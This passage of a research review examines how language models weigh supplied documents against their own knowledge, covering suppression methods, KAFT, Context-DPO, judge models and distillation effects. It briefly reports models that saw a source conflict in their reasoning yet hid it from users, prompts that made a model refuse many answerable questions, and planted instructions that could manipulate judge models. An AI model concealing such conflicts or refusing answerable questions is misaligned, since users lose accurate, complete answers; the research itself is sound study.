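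The nameless models kept their general knowledge, including what a chancellor is and what happens when one person succeeds another. So the experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a small model can read simple texts without knowing facts about the people and places in them. It did not include an arithmetic test like the one ParamMute did so badly on.

### Why never learning a fact differs from suppressing it

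A nameless model never learns to associate "Scholz" with the office, and all its layers develop together without that link. When it reads a document, every layer works as it did in training, unlike in a model with muted layers. The nameless model's success therefore doesn't show that a developer can safely remove facts from a finished model, and ParamMute's poor arithmetic doesn't show that a model needs to know facts to calculate.

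Further training on text without names left most of an ordinary model's recall intact. A developer who wants a model without such facts would therefore probably have to train it from the beginning, which costs far more than adding a prompt or changing a decoding rule.

A nameless model has no outdated answer to overcome, but it also can't supply facts missing from the document, such as the two chancellors' parties.

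### Moving facts to an external store

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, left the names in the text but discouraged the model from memorizing specific facts about them. Training normally adjusts the weights to make each word of the text more likely given the words before it. Zhao and colleagues marked facts such as birth dates and left them out of the sum that training minimizes:

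$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the word at position $t$, and $M$ is the set of positions occupied by marked facts. These facts are in the model's input, but predicting them doesn't lower its training loss, and the model learns instead to request them from a database at the right moment. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this by using the model's internal state as the search query, so the model doesn't have to write one out.

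Feldman and colleagues compared their models with ordinary ones on five sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science. The two kinds of model averaged 55.1% and 55.0% when they had 360 million parameters and were trained on web text. When trained only on Wikipedia, the model with the external store did slightly worse than the ordinary one, scoring 40.6% compared with 41.8%. Guessing would have scored 30.7%, so neither of the Wikipedia-trained models had learned much. Zhao and colleagues also found no loss of general language understanding.

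These results suggest that leaving facts out of the weights does little harm, but they don't reproduce the gains Cohen and colleagues found. On PIQA, Feldman and colleagues' web-trained model scored half a point lower than the ordinary one, whereas Cohen and colleagues' nameless model had gained almost six points. Feldman and colleagues used smaller models and did not fine-tune them on the tests, so the results may not conflict. But storing fewer facts evidently doesn't automatically improve common sense.

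The separation was also incomplete. With access to the store blocked, the web-trained model still answered 9.2% of TriviaQA questions, about half the ordinary model's 18.6%. When Feldman and colleagues supplied Wikipedia passages and asked the models to complete factual statements, the two scored 86.5% and 86.4%, so they used the passages about equally well. But completing a statement is an easy form of reading, and Zhao and colleagues say their method does not yet cover questions that combine several facts.

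### Fine-tuning on false and irrelevant passages

Most developers start with an existing model that already knows many facts. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, fine-tuned Google's T5 and PaLM models, the largest with 540 billion parameters, to choose between the passage and their memory. Let $M$ be the original model, $M'$ the fine-tuned one, $q$ a question and $c$ a passage. Their method, KAFT, trains the model to follow this rule:

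$$M'(c + q) = \begin{cases} \text{the passage's answer} & \text{if } c \text{ answers } q \\ M(q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

KAFT trains the model to give the passage's answer, even when that answer is false. If the passage is irrelevant or missing, KAFT trains the model to give the answer the original model gave without a passage. It therefore teaches the model when to use its knowledge, without weakening that knowledge in general.

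To follow the rule, a model has to read closely enough to tell whether the passage answers the question. In one example, the passage is about how Norman art survives in Britain, as stonework or metalwork, but the question is how British art has survived in Normandy. Other versions of T5 answered "stonework or metalwork", while the KAFT version labeled the passage irrelevant and answered "in museums". Only the KAFT version detected the reversal, so in this case training for faithfulness improved comprehension.

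Li and colleagues compared KAFT with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the target is always the dataset's accepted answer. After KAFT, PaLM 540B did 24 times better at following false passages and six times better at not taking answers from irrelevant ones. It did about as well as before on ordinary passages.

Much of the models' tendency to ignore the text came from flawed training data. Question sets built with a search engine often pair a question with a passage that doesn't answer it. A model trained to give the accepted answer anyway learns to ignore the passage. After training on such data, PaLM 62B followed false passages only 15% of the time. Li and colleagues raised this to 52% without training on any false passages, by changing the targets for irrelevant passages and leaving out the noisiest question set. Cleaner training data can therefore make a model more faithful to the text without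 suppressing its knowledge.

Training on false passages hardly taught the models any false facts. PaLM 540B's closed-book answers matched the false answers 0.7% of the time after KAFT, compared with 0.6% before. The main experiments cover only question answering, so they don't show whether KAFT affects arithmetic or longer chains of reasoning.

Automatic name swapping can produce passages that train a model to read less carefully. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) used it to build 99,094 training examples, and they acknowledge that some of the substitutions are implausible. In one, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", because the program replaced "Chicago" with an Indian city. A model that earns credit for answering "Amritsar" may learn to ignore inconsistencies that would alert a careful reader to a mistake.

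### Training on pairs of answers

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to prefer one of two replies to the same question. For example, a document falsely says that the English footballer Bobby Moore was a US citizen and that Željko Komšić leads the United States. The question is who leads the country Moore was a citizen of. The preferred reply uses the document's claims to reach the answer Komšić, while the rejected one uses the true facts to reach Charles III.

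Their training method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the model gives a reply now and gave it before this training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The expression gets smaller as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

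Bi and colleagues created ConFiQA, the collection of false documents on which Huang and colleagues tested ParamMute, and used it for both training and testing. On questions that need several steps, the percentages of replies before and after training were:

| | Document's answer | Model's own answer | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.4 → 54.3 | 26.8 → 11.3 | 27.8 → 34.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.6 → 54.6 | 44.1 → 21.3 | 25.3 → 24.1 |
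| Mistral 7B | 21.7 → 48.7 | 37.9 → 20.3 | 40.4 → 31.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 21.7 → 61.2 | 48.7 → 20.9 | 29.6 → 17.9 |

The last column is 100 minus the other two. It rose by 6.6 points for Llama 2 7B but fell for the other three models. It would have risen sharply if training had only replaced remembered answers with misreadings. The column also includes replies that mention the document's answer but reject it, so part of the fall may reflect fewer of these rejections instead of better reading.

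Practice with the same kind of document may explain some of the improvement, so Bi and colleagues also used MQuAKE, a different set of multi-step questions, and listed altered facts in the prompt. With one worked example, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 71.3%. The model could evidently still combine supplied facts, at least over a few short steps.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone barely helped. On single-fact questions, it raised Llama 3 8B's share of faithful answers from 35.8% to 36.9%, while DPO raised that share to 69.7%. DPO's larger gain seems to have come from comparing preferred replies with rejected ones.

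Bi and colleagues conclude that their training does not harm the models' general abilities. They tested for side effects only with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and scores changed by slightly more than two points at most. This suggests that the models kept their factual knowledge and could still use it when they had no document. But TruthfulQA requires no reading and little reasoning, so it would probably not detect the kind of damage that ParamMute did to arithmetic. The faithfulness tests used only documents and instructions that contained false facts, so they don't show whether the models also became better at reading accurate ones.

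### When the document is missing or misleading

A model that learns to rely on documents may do worse without them. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were about the right subject. Models trained with a larger share of relevant documents answered better than the others when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or the documents supported a wrong answer.

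Uzunoglu and colleagues count only the true answer as correct, so a model loses marks for following a misleading document, whereas ConFiQA would count that answer as correct. The drop in score when no documents were given is harder to dismiss, because nothing in the prompt conflicted with the right answer.

To test which parts of the network were responsible, they also fine-tuned only the feed-forward layers of some of the smaller models and only the attention layers of others. Training the feed-forward layers made the models better at answering without documents and less easily misled by them. Training the attention layers made the models better at using helpful documents but more easily misled by bad ones. This fits the idea behind ParamMute that feed-forward layers hold much of a model's knowledge. It also suggests that a developer can make a model rely more on documents by training its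 attention layers, without switching off any layers.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny models on four artificial tasks, with examples of the task in each prompt. As the number of examples grew, the models came to rely on them for simple operations on bits and letters, but not for arithmetic and hardly at all for a cipher. They suggest that a model relies on the context when this is easier than learning the rule.

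Training on some unhelpful documents too may prevent the problem. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning only on relevant passages made models especially prone to taking answers from irrelevant ones. KAFT, a fine-tuning method that adds examples with an irrelevant passage or no passage, avoided this.

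## Which tasks suffer when a model is held to the supplied text?

How much a model loses by sticking to the supplied text depends on the task. Telling it to ignore everything else does no harm if it only has to copy the sentence that names the new German chancellor. But if it has to say whether he and his predecessor belong to the same party, and the text doesn't mention parties, the instruction makes the task impossible.

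### One fact, five tasks

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested models on different tasks built from the same facts. To identify each model's prior beliefs, they first asked it, in several wordings, whether each possible answer to a question was right. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the others.

They then paired each question with passages that matched the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model answers that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that the gravity of Mars made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

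In another example, a model believes that most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing, and the passage describes jobs in IT, medicine and trading. The right answer depends on the task:

| Task | What the model has to do | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about IT |
| Context-only | Answer only from the passage | IT, medicine and trading |
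| Knowledge-only | Ignore the passage | Fishing |
| Combined | Use both the passage and its own knowledge | Both |
| Retrieval | Answer from two passages that disagree | Both |

Every task except extraction was multiple-choice, with four options. Qwen2.5 14B, an open model, got these scores in percent:

| | Agrees | Plausible conflict | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
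| Extraction | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Context-only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Knowledge-only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

Conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge hardly affected extraction, but it greatly lowered scores on context-only and knowledge-only tasks. Scores also fell for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested. On context-only tasks, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. On knowledge-only tasks, it scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 33.7% with plausible contradictions, and 71.8% with implausible ones.

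The knowledge-only loss comes from using the passage instead of recalled knowledge. GPT-5.2 answered 71.8% of the questions correctly when the passages offered no help, so it could recall at least that share of the answers. With plausible passages, it answered fewer than half as many correctly, although it was still told to ignore them.

The context-only loss is harder to interpret. When a passage agrees with a model's memory, the model can misread it and still answer correctly, so some of the loss comes from misreadings that memory had hidden rather than from worse reading. Qwen2.5 14B's extraction scores suggest that it could find the relevant sentence in an implausible passage, and Sun and colleagues used only passages from which two other models had both answered correctly. The model therefore probably made most of the remaining errors by rejecting what the passage stated. But misreading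 could still account for part of the drop, because context-only questions can require some inference and copying a sentence does not.

The size of the drop is also uncertain for at least one small model. In the main results, Mistral 7B scored 65.3% on context-only tasks with agreeing passages and 28.5% with plausible contradictions. In an appendix that varies the wording of the instructions, it scored lower with agreeing passages (44.8%) than with plausible contradictions (57.5%), although Sun and colleagues write that the pattern stayed the same.

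### What helps one task can hurt another

The third column of scores is for plausible passages to which Sun and colleagues added an explanation of why the passage's answer was right. Qwen2.5 14B's context-only score rose almost to its level with agreeing passages, so the model could read the original passages but did not follow them. Its knowledge-only score fell to 4.1%. Guessing among four options would have scored about 25%, so the model was consistently choosing another answer, almost certainly the passage's.

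Repeating the passage without any explanation also improved context-only scores. The paper's abstract says that repetition harms tasks that need the model's own knowledge, but the results section says that it did not distract the models much. The evidence of harm is therefore much stronger for explanations than for repetition.

More forceful instructions had mixed effects. When Sun and colleagues changed "based only on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use", the average score across tasks rose from 46.5% to 49.5% for Mistral 7B but fell from 44.5% to 30.8% for OLMo2 7B, another small open model.

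Models did badly on the combined and retrieval tasks for a different reason. They had to give both answers, and one answer earned partial credit, so a model that always named just one would score 66.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7% on the retrieval task when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6% when it was implausible. Qwen2.5 7B scored about 60% with plausible contradictions but gave exactly the two right answers only 1.3% of the time. Operators can't assume that a model will report a disagreement between sources just because both are in the prompt.

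### Models as judges

Researchers often use one model to grade another's answers against a reference answer. This is a context-only task because the judge should compare the two answers without adding its own opinion. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two people on 50 examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between each person and GPT-4o.

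In one disagreement, the question was whether you can treat a toothache without a dentist, and the reference answer was "yes". The reply was also "yes", but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges more thoroughly by replacing the reference answers with wrong ones and asking whether candidate answers matched the replacements. On school science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every candidate. When the replacement was a wrong answer that the judge itself believed, judges did about as well as with the original references. They could evidently compare two answers, and failed only when the reference contradicted what they believed.

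Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference cut its loss on these questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because the extra steps brought in knowledge from its training.

Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be worse judges, because GPT-5.2 lost the most on knowledge-only tasks. But GPT-5.2 relied too much on the supplied text in those tasks, whereas a biased judge relies on it too little. Lee and colleagues' results also count against the suggestion, since GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of their four question sets. Sun and colleagues also point out that making a judge follow its text more closely is risky, because the text might contain instructions planted to manipulate the judge.

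The same bias may affect Zhou, Li and colleagues' results, which GPT-4o graded. If GPT-4o rejected some answers for being factually false even though they matched the passage, the figures for altered passages understate how often each decoding method followed the text.

### Knowledge that models drop without any intervention

Even without a suppression method, a passage in the prompt can stop a model from using what it knows. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studied questions that need one fact from the passage and one from the model. For example, a question asks for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. The passage states that he was born on Earth, and the model has to supply the fact that the Earth is round.

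They checked beforehand that each model knew the fact it would need, and told it to combine the passage with its own knowledge. The questions were multiple-choice and included an "unknown" option. On biology questions about invented organisms, the models chose "unknown" this often, in percent:

| | No passage | Passage with one fact | Passage, told to trust its own knowledge | Both facts supplied |
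| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.9 | 62.7 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 59.9 | 26.9 | 8.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 65.8 | 46.1 | 35.4 | 20.6 |

Llama 3.1 70B gave up on most questions when one of the two facts it needed was in the text and the other was in its memory, but on almost none when the text contained both. It could read and combine the facts but failed to recall the missing one, which for the user is still a failure of reasoning.

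Cheng and colleagues read 200 of Llama 3.1 70B's failures on questions it had answered correctly without the passage. In 93.5% of them, the model relied only on the passage and the answer options, and even wrote that it lacked the necessary information.

That figure describes only a selected group of failures, and not all of the earlier correct answers came from knowledge. The model couldn't have known anything about an invented organism without the passage. Cheng and colleagues note that models sometimes inferred an organism's properties from its name, so the passage suppressed some educated guesses too.

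Irrelevant passages had a similar effect. Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" for 55.1% of the factual questions it could answer by itself. This fell to 2.3% when Cheng and colleagues told it to write down what it knew before answering, so the model still had the knowledge. Jeripity Venkata cites this research as showing that models disregard their own answers in over 60% of cases across all kinds of knowledge, but Cheng and colleagues give that figure only for scientific questions.

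Stronger models lose much less. OpenAI's o1 chose "unknown" for only 6.1% of the same factual questions, with no special encouragement. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in eleven models on chemistry questions, using software that let each model search several times. Once they could search, the models missed an average of 6.7% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The figure ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large.

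Even Mistral Large gained far more than it lost. It had answered 32.3% of all the questions correctly without searching, so its losses were between 4% and 5% of all the questions, while its accuracy rose to 75.3%. Astaraki and colleagues suspect that misleading search results and interrupted reasoning both contributed to the losses, but they did not separate the two.

### Do current models need suppressing?

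A method that weakens a model's knowledge has little to improve if the model already follows the document. Jeripity Venkata gave five recent models one sentence that contradicted their answers, then asked the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the sentence's answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

They resisted more after committing themselves. In a second version, the model first answered the question, and the user then replied that a new source disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 now followed the sentence 85.1% of the time. For the least-known third of the subjects the figure was 95.3%, and for the best-known third it was 71.7%. (Jeripity Venkata's discussion warns that GPT-5.5 gave way on 94.6% of well-known facts in this version, but according to his own results that was the figure for obscure ones. For well-known facts it was 71.0%.)

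The wording of the instruction made the largest difference. Jeripity Venkata took 100 of the questions and told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. The percentage of answers that followed the document was:

| | Use only the document | Use your own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 11.8 |
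| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 70.8 |

The sentence was the same in both conditions, so the models in the first three rows had clearly understood it and could use or ignore it as instructed. The models in the last two rows may have followed the document partly because they had no better answer. DeepSeek V3 answered only 39.6% of the full set of questions correctly without help.

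For a question like this, a plain instruction does everything suppression is meant to do, so changing the decoding rule or muting layers could only add side effects. The test was easy, though, because one short sentence, usually about a film or a book, stated the answer outright. GPT-5.2 lost 31 points in Sun and colleagues' context-only task, which shows that a recent model can still fail to follow a text when the content is implausible.

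*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, with longer and more realistic documents on health, economics and psychology. All five could answer the questions reliably without a document. When given a document that supported a wrong answer, they usually adopted that answer, and they mentioned the conflict in only about a third of their responses. Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. These three models had understood the document well enough to see that it contradicted what they knew, so here too the problem was which source they chose and what they disclosed.

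Holding a model more closely to the supplied text can do harm when the text is false. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models about news events from before their training ended, and supplied false passages. When the prompt let GPT-5.1 use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it judged correct, it adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time. A second prompt told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from the passage or decline. Adoption of the false answer rose to 74.8%, and most of the additional false answers replaced correct ones. For o4-mini, adoption rose from 33.9% to 87.0%.

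These changes would count as improvements on a test of faithfulness. A third prompt, which warned about misleading passages and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge, restored at least 82.5% of the displaced answers in every model, so the changes don't show that the models had lost their knowledge.

Stronger control is easier to justify when a model writes at length. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 simple facts from a Wikipedia article and asked them to describe its subject. Even with 30 or more facts supplied, about a third of the statements in the answers came from outside the text. GPT-4o, for example, added that a Boeing 717 can carry up to 117 passengers. The additions didn't contradict the text and the prompt hadn't forbidden them, but an operator who needs a source for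 every claim would have to remove them. These models are two years old, and Tao and colleagues did not test whether a stricter prompt would have been enough to prevent the additions.

### Errors when the passage is right

Lai and Huang's prompt to check the passage caused many errors even when the passage and the model's memory both supported the right answer, so using the wrong source can't explain them. With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%. However, 97.5% of the correct answers it lost became refusals, so hardly any of the loss came from misreading.

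GPT-5.1's accuracy fell less, from 86.9% to 78.0%, on events that happened after its training. It was even less able to confirm passages about those events, so being unable to confirm the passage probably doesn't explain why it declined. Whatever made it decline, the prompt lost the user nearly a third of the right answers without making the model worse at reading.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports apparently stronger evidence of lost comprehension. Pandey re-asked questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered correctly by itself, this time with a passage containing the accepted answer. The model got only 58.4% right. Telling a smaller model in the same family that it could fall back on its own knowledge made almost no difference.

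Several features of the test could produce this result even if the model did not misread the passages. Pandey chose each passage because it contained the words of the answer, but a passage can contain "1979" without dating the event in the question. He also required an exact match with the accepted answer and ran the model in a compressed form. Of all the model's errors with such passages, 24% were refusals and another 7 to 8% were correct or partly correct answers in the wrong form.

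The results are also suspiciously low on questions that the model could not answer by itself. Qwen2.5 7B got 14.6% of these questions right when the answer appeared in the passage, or about 21% under more lenient scoring. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, scored 53% and 60% on comparable questions from those two sets in Huang and colleagues' test. The gap suggests that many of Pandey's passages mentioned the answer without supporting it. Someone would have to check by hand that each passage answers its question before concluding that a passage damages a small model's reading.

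## Is there a general tension between faithfulness and accuracy?

If a hoax page names Klingbeil as Germany's chancellor, no answer about who is chancellor can be both faithful to the page and true. This trade-off between *targets* follows from what faithfulness and accuracy mean, so even a model that read perfectly and knew everything would face it. A separate trade-off in *ability* may arise if pushing a model toward the text or its own knowledge makes it worse at using one or both. ParamMute's loss in arithmetic, where no text was false, is an example.

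Most conflict tests use false documents, so a model can score lower on accuracy either because it followed the document or because making it more faithful weakened its abilities. When the document is accurate, the faithful answer is also true, so a lower score points to weaker abilities.

### When does it pay to follow the document?

Suppose two models answer 100 questions on which the document and their memory disagree. Both understand the documents perfectly, and their memory is right whenever the document is wrong. One model always gives the document's answer. The other chooses between the document and its memory, following 90% of the documents that are right and rejecting 70% of those that are wrong.

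| | Document right 80 times | Document right 30 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows: true answers | 80 | 30 |
| Chooses: true answers | 72 + 14 = 86 | 27 + 49 = 76 |
| Always follows: faithful answers | 100 | 100 |
| Chooses: faithful answers | 72 + 6 = 78 | 27 + 21 = 48 |

The model that always follows its documents is perfectly faithful in both columns, but only as accurate as those documents. When 80 documents are correct, the choosing model loses 8 correct answers by rejecting correct documents and gains 14 by rejecting incorrect ones. When only 30 are correct, it loses 3 and gains 49.

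Choosing does not always win. Let $f$ be the share of documents that are right, $s$ the share of right documents that the model follows, and $t$ the share of wrong ones that it rejects. Choosing gives more true answers only if

$$(1 - f)\,t > f\,(1 - s)$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $t = 0.7$, this requires $f$ to be below 87.5%. If 95 of the 100 documents were right, the model that chooses would give 89 true answers, and the model that always follows the document would give 95. An operator with a well-kept archive may therefore get more true answers by telling the model to follow it, but an operator who searches the open web may not.

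*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides real figures of this kind. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini each question twice, once with a correct document and once with an incorrect one. In the ordinary method, the model answered with the document in the prompt. In the other method, it wrote one answer from memory and one from the document, then reasoned about which to trust. The table gives its accuracy in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of correct documents above which the ordinary method would score higher.

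| | Closed-book | Ordinary: right / wrong document | Choosing: right / wrong document | Ordinary wins above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 81.7 | 96.0 / 12.3 | 92.3 / 71.3 | 94 |
| PopQA | 56.7 | 97.7 / 11.0 | 93.0 / 51.0 | 89 |
| Natural Questions | 62.0 | 88.7 / 10.3 | 80.3 / 51.0 | 83 |
| FreshQA | 53.0 | 96.3 / 2.3 | 82.7 / 47.0 | 77 |
| ClashEval | 20.0 | 85.3 / 12.0 | 82.0 / 17.0 | 60 |

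If 80% of the TriviaQA documents were right, the ordinary method would score 79% and choosing would score 88%. If 30% were right, the scores would be 37% and 78%. These are close to the invented figures, although the real questions include some on which the document and the model's memory agreed. On ClashEval, GPT-4o mini knew few of the answers, so rejecting a wrong document rarely led it to the right answer.

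Huang, Chen and colleagues average a model's accuracy with correct documents and its accuracy with wrong ones, and call the result "situated faithfulness". The name is confusing because the score credits only true answers, so it measures accuracy. Weighting the two accuracies equally also assumes that half of all documents are wrong, which favors letting the model choose between the document and its own knowledge.

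A decoding rule that pushes every answer toward the document does the most damage on questions the model could already answer correctly. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examines AdaCAD, a form of contrastive decoding that pushes harder toward the document when the model's predictions with and without it differ more. A large difference is a sign of conflict but doesn't show which source is wrong. On questions the model could answer correctly by itself, wrong documents led to wrong answers 70% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 20% with ordinary decoding.

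### Do methods that raise factuality make models ignore the text?

Some methods instead try to make a model more reliably state what it already knows, without teaching it new facts. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such methods make models worse at following the text in the prompt.

Bi, Liu and colleagues applied several methods for improving factuality to Llama 2 chat models. Two of these, DoLa and ICD, are forms of contrastive decoding. DoLa compares the predictions of different layers, and ICD compares the model with a version deliberately made prone to false statements. ITI and TruthX adjust the numbers inside the network as it runs. To measure factuality, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. To measure faithfulness, they used MQuAKE, whose questions need several steps and come with altered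 facts. In one prompt, the altered facts are that Stan Lee created the wrestling show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German. The model must then name the official language of the country where the show's creator's spouse is a citizen. The faithful answer is German.

The results for the 7B model, with ten worked examples in the MQuAKE prompts, were:

| | TruthfulQA score | MQuAKE accuracy (%) | MQuAKE with written reasoning (%) |
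| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No method | 54.6 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| DoLa | 60.8 | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| ICD | 69.1 | 64.9 | 60.5 |
| ITI | 54.7 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| TruthX | 73.9 | 32.7 | 26.5 |

(Bi, Liu and colleagues report some of the losses in points and others as percentages of the original score, so the raw accuracies are a better guide.)

TruthX looks like a clear trade-off between faithfulness and factuality, with the largest gain in factuality and by far the largest loss in faithfulness. ITI doesn't fit this pattern, since it lost almost 14 points on MQuAKE and gained only 0.1 on TruthfulQA. On the 13B model, ITI and another contrastive method both lowered this TruthfulQA score and reduced MQuAKE accuracy by at least 12 points. If faithfulness fell simply because factuality rose, these methods should have improved factuality to some degree.

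The methods probably made the models rely more on memory and also disrupted the format of their replies. In a separate analysis, every method lowered the probability of words expressing the new fact and raised the probability of words expressing the old one, so the models did shift toward memory. But Bi, Liu and colleagues also count a reply as unfaithful if it doesn't follow the format of the worked examples, and a method that disturbs the network could cause such failures without making the model more confident in its facts. They also tried a procedure that splits each question into single steps and checks each step against the altered facts. All four methods still reduced the 7B model's accuracy, from 54.5% to between 22.6% and 39.4%, so difficulty in combining several facts at once is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

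Because the test uses altered facts, it also doesn't separate the two trade-offs. A model that says the official language of the US is not German fails the test even though its answer is true. Using accurate articles about recent events would separate the two trade-offs.

### Better answers, less use of the evidence

Ordinary training can have a similar side effect even when it isn't meant to strengthen the model's memory. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied *on-policy distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student writes an answer, and at each word the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

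The student was Qwen3 4B, and the questions came from QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing papers. Xu and colleagues changed one decisive fact in each test paper, along with every sentence that depended on it, so that the paper supported a different answer. They call it *evidence bypass* when a model answers correctly from the original paper and gives the same answer after the change. The table also includes their remedy, paired distillation. All figures are percentages.

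| | Before distillation | Standard distillation | Paired distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on original papers | 49.0 | 52.4 | 51.9 |
| Correct on edited papers | 44.5 | 39.2 | 42.7 |
| Evidence bypass | 20.1 | 35.8 | 25.9 |
| Declined when the evidence was missing | 22.0 | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Claims that the paper supported | 69.8 | 57.0 | 65.4 |

Standard distillation made the student better at answering but less responsive to the paper's content. The bypass figures are shares of the questions each model first answered correctly. As a share of all questions, bypass rose from about 10% to 19%. That rise is more than enough to account for the 5.3-point loss on edited papers, so the student was mostly keeping old answers rather than making new misreadings.

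The edited papers were false, so part of this loss could come from the targets. The fourth row of the table is harder to explain that way. When Xu and colleagues deleted the necessary evidence, the distilled student correctly said less often that the paper didn't contain the answer, and it made more claims that the paper didn't support. Bypass rose most where the student had most strongly favored the original answer before training, by 20 points in the quarter of questions with the strongest preference compared with 5 in the quarter with the weakest.

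The cause may be that standard training rewards the student model equally for reading an answer and for remembering it. If every training question comes with a single document, a model that reads "Merz" in the article and a model that always answers "Merz" get the same score. Xu and colleagues therefore train on pairs of documents that support different answers to the same question, so a model that ignores the documents can be right about at most one of each pair.

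They also add a penalty. Let document $D_A$ support answer $A$ and document $D_B$ support answer $B$. The score $s(A \mid D_A)$ is the average log probability of the words in answer $A$ when the model has $D_A$. The penalty is

$$[m - s(A \mid D_A) + s(B \mid D_A)]_+ + [m - s(B \mid D_B) + s(A \mid D_B)]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The penalty disappears only when each document makes its own answer beat the other by at least the margin $m$. A model that ignores the documents gives $A$ the same score with both of them, and likewise $B$, so its penalty can never fall below $2m$.

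On QASPER, paired distillation recovered 3.5 of the 5.3 points (66%) lost on edited papers and kept 85% of the gain on the original ones. Across two question sets and two student model sizes, it recovered 54% to 66% of the loss and kept 80% to 85% of the gain.

The penalty was essential. When Xu and colleagues added the edited documents to standard distillation without it, bypass fell from 35.8% to 27.2%, but accuracy on edited papers also fell slightly, from 39.2% to 38.5%. On balance, the student had replaced its old answers with other wrong answers or refusals. Critics of suppression describe the same pattern, although this method does not suppress knowledge. Besides making the old answer less likely, training also had to favor the answer in the document.

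### Reasoning step by step can strengthen memory

Reasoning before answering may help a model follow a document more carefully, but it also helps the model recall what it already knows. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 models on factual questions without any documents, with reasoning on and off. Most of the questions needed only one fact, so there was little to reason about, but all the models still recalled more with reasoning on. On one of the two question sets, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3 32B answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts.

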